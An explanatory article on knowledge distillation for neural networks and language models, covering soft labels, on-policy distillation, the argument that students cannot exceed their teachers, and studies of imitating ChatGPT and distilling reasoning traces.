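# Distillation chains and whether student models can surpass their teachers

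## What distillation is

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the standard case, the teacher is large and expensive to run, and the developer hopes to get a smaller, cheaper student that keeps most of its performance. Developers also use distillation to merge several specialist models into one, and some train their own models on a competitor's outputs. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also copy its mistakes, so it could not surpass the teacher. Whether real students can surpass their teachers depends a good deal on what the teacher passes to the student, and the word "distillation" covers several procedures.

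### How a language model learns to predict text

A language model handles text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that they add up to one. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each new token therefore depends on the tokens already generated, including any mistakes.

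Training scores the same predictions against existing text. At each position, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, about 0.7 if it was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An optimiser lowers the average loss by changing the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, in small steps.

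Pretraining applies this procedure to a very large body of general text. According to *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, this stage gives a model its command of language, world knowledge and broad reasoning. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been tuned to behave as an assistant, so it may well follow a question with another question. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good replies. Distillation can be used at either stage.

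### Soft labels and the distillation loss

Distillation predates today's language models. In 2006, Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil wanted to match the accuracy of an ensemble, a group of models whose combined predictions are usually better than a single member's, without having to run every model. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) describes how the three ran unlabelled data through the ensemble, recorded its scores, and trained a small network to reproduce them. The small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

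Ba and Caruana found a similar benefit for networks with a single hidden layer. On a speech-recognition task, such a network with about 12 million parameters had an error rate of 23.1% after training on the original labels. A network of about the same size, trained on the same recordings to imitate an ensemble of nine deeper networks, had an error rate of 21.6%, compared with 18.5% for the ensemble. So a network of that size could represent a better solution than the one found by ordinary training on the labels.

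*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the name "distillation" and explained why a teacher's outputs can make better training material than hard labels. A hard label marks one answer as correct and all the others as equally wrong. A soft label gives the teacher's probability for every answer, including the wrong ones. In the paper's example, a good image classifier will hardly ever label a photograph of a BMW as a garbage truck, but it gives "garbage truck" a far higher probability than "carrot".

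Ba and Caruana give an example with three answers whose logits are 30, 20 and 10, and these numbers fit the BMW case well enough to illustrate it. The table also includes temperature, written T. Hinton and colleagues divide every logit by T before applying softmax, so the probabilities become more even as T rises.

| Label | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
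| Soft label, T = 1 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000000002 |
| Soft label, T = 5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Soft label, T = 10 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

At T = 1 the garbage truck is about 22,000 times as probable as the carrot, but both probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect training. At T = 10 the same preference is large enough for a student to learn from. (Temperature has a second use, in generating text. Near zero, the model always gives its most probable token; higher values make the choice more random.)

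The usual training objective mixes the teacher's soft labels with the true answers:

loss = (1 − α) × loss on true data + α × KL(teacher ‖ student)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is the sum, over all possible answers, of the teacher's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. The sum is zero when the two distributions are identical. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of the two terms. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, write the second term as a cross-entropy instead. This doesn't affect the student's training, because the two expressions differ only by an amount that stays constant while the student trains, as Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*.

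Suppose one student has learned the teacher's three logits exactly and another has swapped the logits for the garbage truck and the carrot. Both give the BMW the same probability, so their hard-label loss is identical and only the second term, the KL divergence, differs. It is zero for the first student. For the second, it is about 0.0005 at T = 1 and about 0.155 at T = 10, which is why raising the temperature matters. Raising the temperature also shrinks the soft-label term's gradient by a factor of T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply that term by T² to compensate.

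In their experiments on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at T = 20. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set correctly, after they corrected its bias against predicting 3, because the soft labels on the other digits had carried some information about which of them look like a 3.

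With language models, developers sometimes drop the true-data term. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) set α to 1 in experiments with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and found the results statistically similar to those of the best mixture. Dropping the term still matters for whether a student can surpass its teacher, because training on the true answers can pull the student away from the teacher where the teacher is wrong. Without them, all the guidance in that round of training comes from the teacher.

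### Four forms of distillation

For language models, distillation procedures differ in where the training text comes from and what the student is trained to match. These differences determine how much access to the teacher a developer needs.

| Form | Who writes the text | What the student matches | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | People or the teacher | The teacher's probabilities at each position | Probabilities, which in practice usually means the weights |
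| Sequence-level distillation | The teacher | The tokens of the teacher's answers | Text only |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | The teacher | The tokens of the working and the answer | Text only, if it includes the working |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's probabilities at each position of the student's text | Probabilities, though text-only substitutes exist |

Matching probabilities applies the soft-label method token by token. It normally requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary, since otherwise their probabilities cover different tokens. Most outsiders also can't use it because, as *SODA* (2026) notes, commercial interfaces to frontier models return text and not the full probabilities.

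Kim and Rush developed sequence-level distillation for machine translation. They reasoned that a student should ideally match the teacher's probabilities over whole sentences, because an early wrong word leads to errors in the words after it. But the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length, which makes it infeasible to compute the loss over all of them, so they used one sentence per input. They trained a teacher, had it translate the training set by beam search (a procedure that keeps the few most promising partial sentences at each step), and trained the student on those translations as if they were the correct ones.

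This approximation worked even though it looks crude. On their German–English data, the sentence that the search picked out held only 1.3% of the teacher's probability on average. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality. When it and an undistilled baseline both took the most probable word at each step, the student scored 4.2 points higher on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

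Developers can also sample the teacher's text at random instead of using beam search to look for its most probable sentence. Thinking Machines Lab observes that random samples give an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so training on them has the same objective as matching the probabilities directly. A developer with text-only access therefore mainly loses efficiency, since each sampled token shows only one choice, while the probabilities cover every alternative. Beam search doesn't give an unbiased estimate, because it keeps only the most probable sentence it finds.

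A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes out before its final answer. Fine-tuning on traces uses the same loss as sequence-level distillation, but the student also imitates the intermediate steps. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an Alibaba base model with 8 billion parameters, on 400,000 prompts with responses by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. The student reached 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. A company that sells a model's answers can block this kind of training by hiding the traces.

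### The student's own mistakes

All training on a teacher's text has the same weakness. The student learns to predict the next token in passages the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue passages it wrote itself. If it makes a mistake the teacher never makes, it has to continue a kind of text it never saw in training, which makes another mistake more likely. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves come from positions a novice seldom reaches.

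In the worst case, doubling the length of an answer roughly quadruples the expected damage from these errors. Suppose the student errs with a small probability ε at each token while the text so far resembles its training data, and one error ruins everything after it. The chance of a slip somewhere in an answer of T tokens (T here is length, not temperature) is then about εT, and that slip can spoil up to T tokens, so the expected number of spoiled tokens grows in proportion to εT². Song and Zheng cite a bound of this form from earlier work on imitation learning. A student may recover from many of its slips, but the bound suggests why the problem would be most serious for long chains of reasoning.

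On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on its own answers. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) had the student generate an answer, computed the teacher's probabilities at every position of that answer, and moved the student's probabilities towards them. The student therefore gets guidance on the kind of text it tends to produce. For students that already had some fine-tuning, the gains were 2.1 times as large as those from older distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic problems.

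Thinking Machines Lab gives an example with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because the ice melts. The student, a model with 4 billion parameters, treated it as an arithmetic problem. The much larger teacher assigned low probability to the tokens that began each mistaken step, and those tokens received the heaviest penalties. The final wrong answer received no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding text.

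On-policy distillation can also take less computation than reinforcement learning, which rewards whole attempts for their outcome. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), in figures reprinted by Thinking Machines Lab, compares the two methods on a student that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after training on teacher text. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours.

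On-policy distillation has its own limits. The teacher has to judge passages it would never have written, and Song and Zheng report that, in mathematics, a fixed teacher continues a student's passage less accurately the longer the passage gets. The standard version also needs the teacher's probabilities, at least for the tokens the student chose. For teachers that provide only text, developers have built substitutes that grade the student's whole answer. One trains an extra network to distinguish teacher answers from student answers and uses its output as a reward. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) analyses another kind, which relies on written grading criteria. Both respond to the student's current behaviour without recovering the teacher's token-by-token preferences.

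### Verifiers, inference compute and chains

None of these four forms checks whether the teacher is right. That requires a verifier, which is any check that accepts or rejects an output, such as a known answer, a unit test, a proof checker or a trained grader. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training tasks whose solutions a set of rules or a program can check. For each question involving images, the developers sampled 16 responses from an early version of their strongest model and discarded the question if all 16 were wrong.

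Sampling 16 responses takes about 16 times as much inference compute as sampling one. Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it answers, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Developers can use it for many attempts or for one long stretch of reasoning, so a comparison between teacher and student means little unless both were allowed the same number of samples and tokens.

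A student can become the teacher of another model. A sequence of models linked this way is a distillation chain, and each step from teacher to student is a generation. For example, Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B as a student of a larger model, either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. Thinking Machines Lab then used Qwen3-8B as the teacher in an on-policy experiment, with a student that started from Qwen3-8B-Base. This chain has three models and two generations, although Qwen3-8B was not the last student's only teacher, because that student had already trained on text from QwQ-32B.

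## The argument that a student cannot exceed its teacher

The imitation ceiling is the claim that a student trained only to match its teacher can at best equal it. The claim holds under certain assumptions, which real training often breaks. It is also easy to appear to refute the claim by accidentally giving the student better conditions than the teacher, so the conditions of the comparison need to be set first.

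### What counts as surpassing

A student surpasses its teacher if it scores higher on the same test with the same budget of samples and tokens. The budget matters because a teacher's score depends on it. Suppose a teacher gives the right answer to question A 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 25% of the time. On question B, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time.

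| How the teacher answers | Chance of being right on A | Chance of being right on B |
|---|---|---|
| One sample at temperature 1 | 40% | 30% |
| One sample at a temperature near zero | 100% | 0% |
| Very many samples, keeping the most frequent answer | close to 100% | close to 0% |
| Ten samples, with a verifier to pick out a right one | 99.4% | 97.2% |

A student that answers question A correctly 60% of the time beats this teacher when the teacher is sampled once, but loses to it when the teacher runs at low temperature. On question B, a student with 60% accuracy beats the teacher in every setup except the one with a verifier. So a developer who runs the student at low temperature should run the teacher at low temperature too.

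Real models show the same sensitivity. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) uses Qwen3-8B as the teacher of smaller Qwen3 models. Qwen3-8B can reason at length before it answers (thinking mode) or answer directly (non-thinking mode). Averaged over three mathematics tests, it got 85.7% of single attempts right with thinking and 59.5% without. A student with 4 billion parameters, distilled in thinking mode, got 65.1%. The student is therefore 5.6 points ahead if only it uses thinking mode, and 20.6 points behind if both models do. The same student solved 85.5% of the problems at least once in 32 or 48 attempts. That is close to the teacher's single-attempt score, but it took dozens of attempts, and somebody would still have to pick out the right ones.

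A student that leads its teacher on one test may trail on another. Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, compared an 8-billion-parameter student with its 30-billion-parameter teacher, using 16 attempts per problem and the same temperature and length limit for both. The student averaged 76.1% over six mathematics tests and the teacher 73.8%. The student's average meets the definition of surpassing the teacher, but the student trailed on two of the six tests, and mathematics was the only subject. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a retained score isn't sufficient evidence of successful distillation, because a student can lose properties that the score doesn't measure.

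Finally, many reported gains from distillation are measured against the same student trained without distillation, not against the teacher. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical image classifiers, one on a teacher's outputs and one on the true labels. On a set of flower photographs, the distilled student scored 41.4%, higher than its label-trained twin at 35.8% but far below the teacher at 86.6%. On a set of car photographs, the distilled student scored 73.8% and the teacher 55.0%. However, the label-trained twin scored 70.2%, so most of that lead would have existed without distillation.

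### Three premises

The argument for a ceiling can be put as three premises:

1. Everything the student learns about the task comes from the teacher.
2. The best possible outcome of imitation is an exact copy of the teacher's distribution over answers.
3. Every departure from that copy is an error.

If all three premises are true, the student can at best match its teacher. Premise 1 fails if the student has useful knowledge from pretraining, or if the developer adds correct answers or a verifier. Premise 2 fails if the developer can get better performance from the copy than the teacher usually gives, for instance by sampling at low temperature to suppress the copy's rarer mistakes. Premise 3 fails wherever the teacher is wrong and the student gives a better answer.

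Where premise 1 holds, theory supports the ceiling quite firmly. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (Hara and Hino, 2026) analyses a simple mathematical model in which the teacher lacks one factor of the true rule and the student sees only the teacher's outputs. It proves that the strength of the missing factor affects neither the student's training nor how closely the student matches the teacher. The student's error against the true rule, however, rises with that strength, so a developer who tracked only the match between student and teacher would see nothing wrong. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds a similar limit for linear regression, but its result covers only students whose features the teacher can also represent.

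Fang and colleagues trained a student that beat its teacher, using a method that breaks premises 1 and 2. At each token, the method compares the student with its own base model to find the preferences the student has acquired since pretraining. It then strengthens those preferences, but only where the teacher's probabilities point in the same direction. The comparison with the base model determines the size of each change. Plain on-policy distillation from the same teacher, with the same number of training responses, reached 65.7%, compared with the teacher's 73.8%. The method still needed the teacher. When Fang and colleagues removed the requirement that the teacher's probabilities agree, in a test with a smaller student, that student got every problem wrong.

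Some of that student's gain may have come from ability it already had. It started as Qwen3-8B and was tested in non-thinking mode, and *Solving Without Stopping* shows how much better Qwen3-8B does when it can think. Training may have carried some of its thinking-mode ability over into direct answers. The student would still have surpassed its teacher, but that extra ability wouldn't have come from the teacher.

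### A perfect copy of several experts

Premise 2 has a short mathematical core, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, state as their Proposition 1. It covers a student that learns from several teachers, called experts. Suppose there are k experts, and for each input x, one of them, picked uniformly at random, supplies the answer y. Write fᵢ(y|x) for the probability that expert i gives answer y. The training data then follow the average of the experts' distributions:

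f̄(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)]

A student with unlimited data, and no limit on what it can represent, minimises the usual training loss by reproducing f̄ exactly. Now give each answer a reward r(x, y), such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward of a model f is

R(f) = sum over all x and y of p(x) × f(y|x) × r(x, y)

where p(x) is the probability that input x appears on the test. The model's probabilities enter this sum only as multipliers, so R is linear in f, and the average of several distributions earns the average of their rewards:

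R(f̄) = (1/k) × [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)]

An average can't exceed its largest member. If three experts are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, a perfect imitator of all three is right 70% of the time, which is worse than the best expert. With a single teacher, a perfect imitator is exactly as accurate as the teacher.

The proof itself leaves no room for escape, so any way past it has to go through the assumptions. One is that the student samples at temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues show that a lower temperature can lift a student above all its experts, and some of their chess models did outplay every player in their training data. (With a single model as the teacher, the fair comparison is again with that teacher at the same low temperature.)

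Another assumption is that the expert who answers each question is chosen at random. Suppose two experts each know a different half of the questions on a test and would get the rest wrong, but each answers only the questions they know. Each expert would score 50% on the full test, while a student that copied their pooled answers would score 100%. Zhang and colleagues mention this possibility and leave it to future work. This possibility seems relevant to human text, since people tend to write about things they know.

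Proposition 1 also requires the reward to be an average over single answers. Suppose one expert always solves problem 1 and never problem 2, and the other expert does the reverse. A perfect copy of the mixture solves each problem half the time, so with one attempt it scores 50%, the same as each expert. With two attempts per problem, it solves each with probability 75%, while both experts stay at 50%. So Proposition 1 doesn't rule out a student surpassing the experts on a test that allows repeated attempts, even if the student and the experts get the same number of attempts.

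### When students fail to copy

Premise 3 can be tested by checking whether students that match their teachers more closely are also more accurate. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) did this with image classifiers in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, leaving true labels out of the main experiments so that all the guidance came from the teacher. They began with an easy case, in which a small network taught an identical network to read handwritten digits. Given enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of the test set and only matched its accuracy, as the ceiling argument predicts.

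Stanton and colleagues then moved to CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and to a larger network, again using the same architecture for teacher and student. The student trained on the original photographs was more accurate than its teacher. When they added synthetic images to the student's training set, the student agreed with the teacher more often and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's, so its earlier disagreements with the teacher had, on balance, made it more accurate.

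Premise 3 is better supported when the teacher is much stronger than the student. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, students that agreed with it more closely tended to be slightly more accurate. With a five-network ensemble, however, the training images that produced the most accurate students did not produce the closest copies of the teacher, and agreement never rose above about 86%.

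A student with the same architecture as its teacher has enough capacity to match it exactly. Stanton and colleagues traced the failure to do so mainly to optimisation. In one test, the student's agreement with the teacher was still below 85% after 5,000 passes through the data, even on the training images. When they started the student with weights 37.5% of the way from random values to the teacher's final weights, agreement rose to nearly 100%.

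Another of their experiments suggests that information from the correct labels can reach the student through the teacher. They split the photographs in half, trained the teacher on one half, and distilled one student on each half. The student that used the teacher's own training photographs resembled the teacher less and was more accurate. This is probably because the teacher had seen the correct labels for those photographs, so it gave that student better answers than its test score would suggest.

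Later work mostly supports the view that matching the teacher and performing well are separate things. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) shows mathematically that if a teacher does much worse on new data than on its training data, a student can have a much smaller drop only by diverging further from the teacher. *Beyond Single Tokens* (2026) describes students of diffusion models, which generate an output by removing noise over many steps. The students used far fewer steps than their teachers and tended to outperform them. Paradoxically, the paper notes, adding steps must eventually make such a student worse, because its performance converges to the teacher's.

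*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested student language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On mathematical reasoning, it found no statistically significant link between a student's accuracy and how often its answers agreed with the teacher's. Accurate students often didn't reproduce the teacher's reasoning either, but this is weaker evidence because the paper measured similarity in reasoning by overlap in wording, and two models can make the same argument in different words.

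Copying the teacher seems to matter most when a student has little data of its own. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that distillation raised accuracy by about 25 points over training on labels when students had a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training set, and by about 2 points when they had all of it. Even with scarce data, the distilled students' internal features closely resembled the teacher's, while those of the label-trained students did not. When a student has very little data, most of its departures from a good teacher are probably errors.

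### Three thought experiments

Suppose a teacher's training data never included the birth year of some minor composer, so it guesses when asked. A student trained only on its answers learns to guess in the same way. Lowering the temperature or taking a vote over many samples doesn't help, because the teacher's guesses don't favor the correct year. Similarly, in Hara and Hino's model, no amount of imitation can recover the missing factor. The student can learn the year only from another source, such as its own pretraining data, and even then training on the teacher's guesses may erase it.

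Next, suppose the teacher solves a puzzle once in a hundred tries. A faithful copy will do the same. Lowering the temperature will usually make things worse, since it favors the most common answer, which is probably wrong. It would help if the wrong answers were so scattered that none came up as often as the right one. Over a hundred independent tries, however, the teacher has a 63% chance of solving the puzzle at least once, and a verifier could pick out the correct solution for training. If the student then solved the puzzle on half of its first attempts, it would be far ahead of the teacher sampled once, but still behind the teacher with a hundred tries and the verifier.

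The third case is a mistake the teacher always makes. For example, it might treat every fourth year as a leap year and so always count 1900 as one, although century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. All its samples contain the same error, so voting confirms it, and a verifier has no correct sample to keep. Imperfect copying is unlikely to help here, because the wrong rule is simpler than the right one. It might help when the mistake is an exception to a correct rule. If a teacher multiplied correctly except that it always got 7 × 8 wrong, a student that learned the general pattern but not the exception would get 7 × 8 right.

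### Where the student is better and where the teacher is

A student can be ahead overall without being ahead everywhere. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Following the Teacher's Footsteps*, divide the inputs into those where the student has the lower error and those where the teacher does. The student comes out ahead if its total advantage on the student-favoured inputs is larger than its total deficit on the teacher-favoured ones. Suppose it gains 20 points on 30% of the inputs and loses 5 points on the other 70%:

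0.30 × 20 − 0.70 × 5 = 6 − 3.5 = +2.5 points

The student surpasses its teacher by 2.5 points even though it is worse on most inputs. The same arithmetic applies to any two models. It doesn't explain why some inputs would favour the student, but it gives a developer two things to work on.

Feng and colleagues tried to address both with a method called Scheduled Checkpoint Distillation. They fine-tuned a teacher with 8 billion parameters and a student with 3 billion on the same medical tasks, then distilled the teacher into the student. To reduce the student's deficit, they had it learn from saved versions of the teacher at different stages of fine-tuning, so that the target was never too far ahead. To protect its advantage, they had it imitate the teacher most on examples where the fine-tuned teacher had done better than the fine-tuned student. If the student's loss on an example was L_S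 and the teacher's was L_T, imitating the teacher got the weight L_S / (L_S + L_T) and matching the true answer got the rest.

In finding medical terms in Japanese text, the student scored 0.711 and the teacher 0.667. The student's margins on the test items where it scored higher added up to 33.3, and the teacher's to 20.4. Averaged over all the tasks, the student scored 0.763, compared with 0.773 for the teacher and 0.655 for the same student without distillation. Feng and colleagues reported the student's best checkpoint for each task, which may slightly inflate its scores. The training also used the true answers, so the student's leads are not evidence that a student can surpass its teacher by learning from it alone.

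## Copying style without capability

A student model can sound just like its teacher while acquiring hardly any of its knowledge. This was easy to miss in early 2023, when developers had begun to fine-tune freely available base models on text from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and several reported near parity with it. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

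### The False Promise study

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained students from three base models (GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of public ChatGPT output. This text included about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT (a site where users posted their chats), about 27,000 answers from a research dataset, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

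About 70 paid crowd workers then compared the students with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated about 70% of the students' outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. This measure is lenient because ties count in the student's favour. If raters called 40% of the comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly, two equally good models would each score 70%. Still, the result was surprisingly good for such small models. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

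On standard tests, however, the students did no better than their own base models, and sometimes did worse. Gudibande and colleagues found this on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), Natural Questions (short factual questions) and HumanEval (small programming tasks). Training on more ChatGPT text didn't help, but using a larger base model did.

The students had learned ChatGPT's writing style. The table compares their answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. The last column compares ChatGPT's answers with a second sample from ChatGPT, which gives a rough upper limit on similarity.

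| Measure of style | LLaMA base model | Student, 20M tokens | Student, 150M tokens | ChatGPT, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

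The student had fully picked up ChatGPT's authoritative tone after 20 million tokens, and raters without expertise had little else to judge by. In one example, a user asks how actor-critic algorithms, a family of reinforcement learning methods, improve on the older REINFORCE method. The student's answer has the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but its content is wrong throughout. It describes REINFORCE, for instance, as using a separate critic for each action, when the standard version has no critic. The study also excluded programming prompts because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably, so the raters never saw one of the areas where the students were weak.

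Copying style did have some value. The students followed instructions much better than their base models, and they produced less toxic text because they had learned from ChatGPT to decline certain requests.

### Broad and narrow imitation

The students above imitated ChatGPT across everything users happened to ask. Gudibande and colleagues also tried narrow imitation, on a single kind of task. They took ten question-answer pairs from the Natural Questions validation set, showed ChatGPT five of them at a time, and asked it for similar ones until they had 6,000. The students trained on those pairs improved:

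| Score on Natural Questions | Base model | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the larger student closed 7 of the 11 points between its base model and its teacher.

Gudibande and colleagues attribute the failure of broad imitation to too little data. An imitation dataset about a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data can't supply the knowledge that the base model lacks. Fine-tuning mainly trains the model to use knowledge it already has. They also warn that a student trained to state facts outside its knowledge, like the one in the earlier composer example, may learn to guess.

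This explanation fits the narrow result only if the 6,000 pairs did something other than supply facts, and they probably did. A few thousand pairs are unlikely to contain the answers to most of the test questions, but they would teach a student to answer in a few words. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match, so a correct answer inside a chatty paragraph can score zero. Format may therefore also explain part of the drop after broad imitation. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the losses to a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests. A control group of students trained on equally short answers to unrelated questions would have helped to separate the effect of format from that of knowledge.

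The explanation holds up reasonably well for facts. Gudibande and colleagues also concluded more broadly that imitation doesn't improve coding or problem solving, but that conclusion depended on weak base models and a teacher whose answers showed little working. They acknowledged that better ways of collecting data might change the result.

### What reasoning traces changed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, a report on a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller open models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. On AIME 2024, the best of these students, which had 32 billion parameters, got 72.6% of single attempts right, compared with 79.8% for R1. Even the student with 1.5 billion parameters got 28.9%, three times the score of GPT-4o, a much stronger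 general model that didn't reason at length.

That small student had become good at competition mathematics without becoming a generally better model than GPT-4o. It scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it scored 16.9%, compared with 32.9% for GPT-4o.

Other groups found that far fewer traces were enough. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model already tuned as an assistant, on 17,000 traces from R1. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained the same student on only 1,000 traces from a Google Gemini model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes training the untuned base model on 920 examples from R1.

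| Work | Student | Examples | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Qwen2.5-32B base | 800,000 | 16.8% | 72.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* | Qwen2.5-32B base | 920 | 16.8% | 61.2% |

(The "before" score in the top row comes from the study in the bottom row, which tested the same base model.)

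These scores are noisy. The two groups that used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct report starting scores 10 points apart, a difference of only three problems because AIME 2024 has 30. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports scores from 56.7% to 80.0% across two dozen runs of DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student on the same test, a range as wide as the whole gain in *s1*. But chance is unlikely to explain the gains as a group. The *s1* student also rose from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH-500, which has 500 problems, and the scores in the bottom row are averages over 32 attempts per problem.

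A thousand examples are far too few to teach much mathematics. If Gudibande and colleagues are right that fine-tuning draws on existing knowledge, Qwen2.5 must already have had most of the mathematics it needed. This is plausible, since it solved 84% of MATH-500 before the fine-tuning.

### Unfamiliar tasks, facts and hallucination

Some of the gains carry over to other subjects. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, trained several students only on mathematical traces written by Qwen3-4B, then tested them on general knowledge, science and programming. The average score for Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 27.4% to 37.3%. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 5.6% to 29.4% on LiveCodeBench but fell by about 3 points on GPQA Diamond. Mathematical traces can hardly have taught it to program, so it must already have had that ability. Its starting score was probably low partly because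 untuned base models have trouble producing a usable answer.

After training on 17,000 R1 traces, Li and colleagues' student model improved greatly at competition mathematics but stayed about level or got worse on three other tests. Its score fell from 74.1% to 73.0% on MMLU, from 78.7% to 77.8% on a test of following instructions, and from 42.3% to 33.7% on much easier grade-school mathematics problems in several languages.

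*Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) finds that DeepSeek's own students also improved unevenly on a test set of mostly Chinese text. The students based on Qwen gained 9.5% in logical reasoning but only 1.6% overall, and some students got worse at understanding text or extracting information from it.

*Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports the steepest losses. It tested models on writing logical constraints in a formal language, which R1 had not specialised in. Every Qwen student of R1 scored below the Qwen2.5-Instruct model of the same size. At 32 billion parameters, the student scored 50.8% and the Instruct model 69.9%. The paper attributes this to rote imitation of the teacher's surface outputs. However, DeepSeek didn't start from the Instruct models, so the comparison doesn't show how each student's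 score changed with distillation. The 7-billion-parameter student, for example, started from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. Some of the gap may come from instruction tuning that the students never had.

There is less evidence on factual recall, and DeepSeek's figures for R1 are mixed. Compared with DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same base without R1's long reasoning, R1 scored higher on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions (30.1% against 24.9%), but lower on a Chinese version of the test (63.7% against 68.0%). *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) notes that OpenAI, by contrast, saw more hallucination in its reasoning model o3. The paper finds that models generally hallucinate less if their developers first fine-tune them on traces and then apply reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's students got only the fine-tuning, so that finding doesn't apply to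 them.

Students can also keep abilities that their teacher has lost. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Alibaba reasoning model, scored 42.5% on the instruction-following test. The student that Li and colleagues trained on 17,000 of its traces scored 75.8%, close to its score before that training, so its lead over the teacher came entirely from ability it already had.

### Do traces teach or elicit?

Training on a teacher's traces may improve a student's mathematics by teaching it a skill that its base model lacked. Alternatively, the base model could already reason, and the traces get it to do so by default. If traces mostly draw out existing ability, the imitation ceiling depends more on the student's own ability than on the teacher's.

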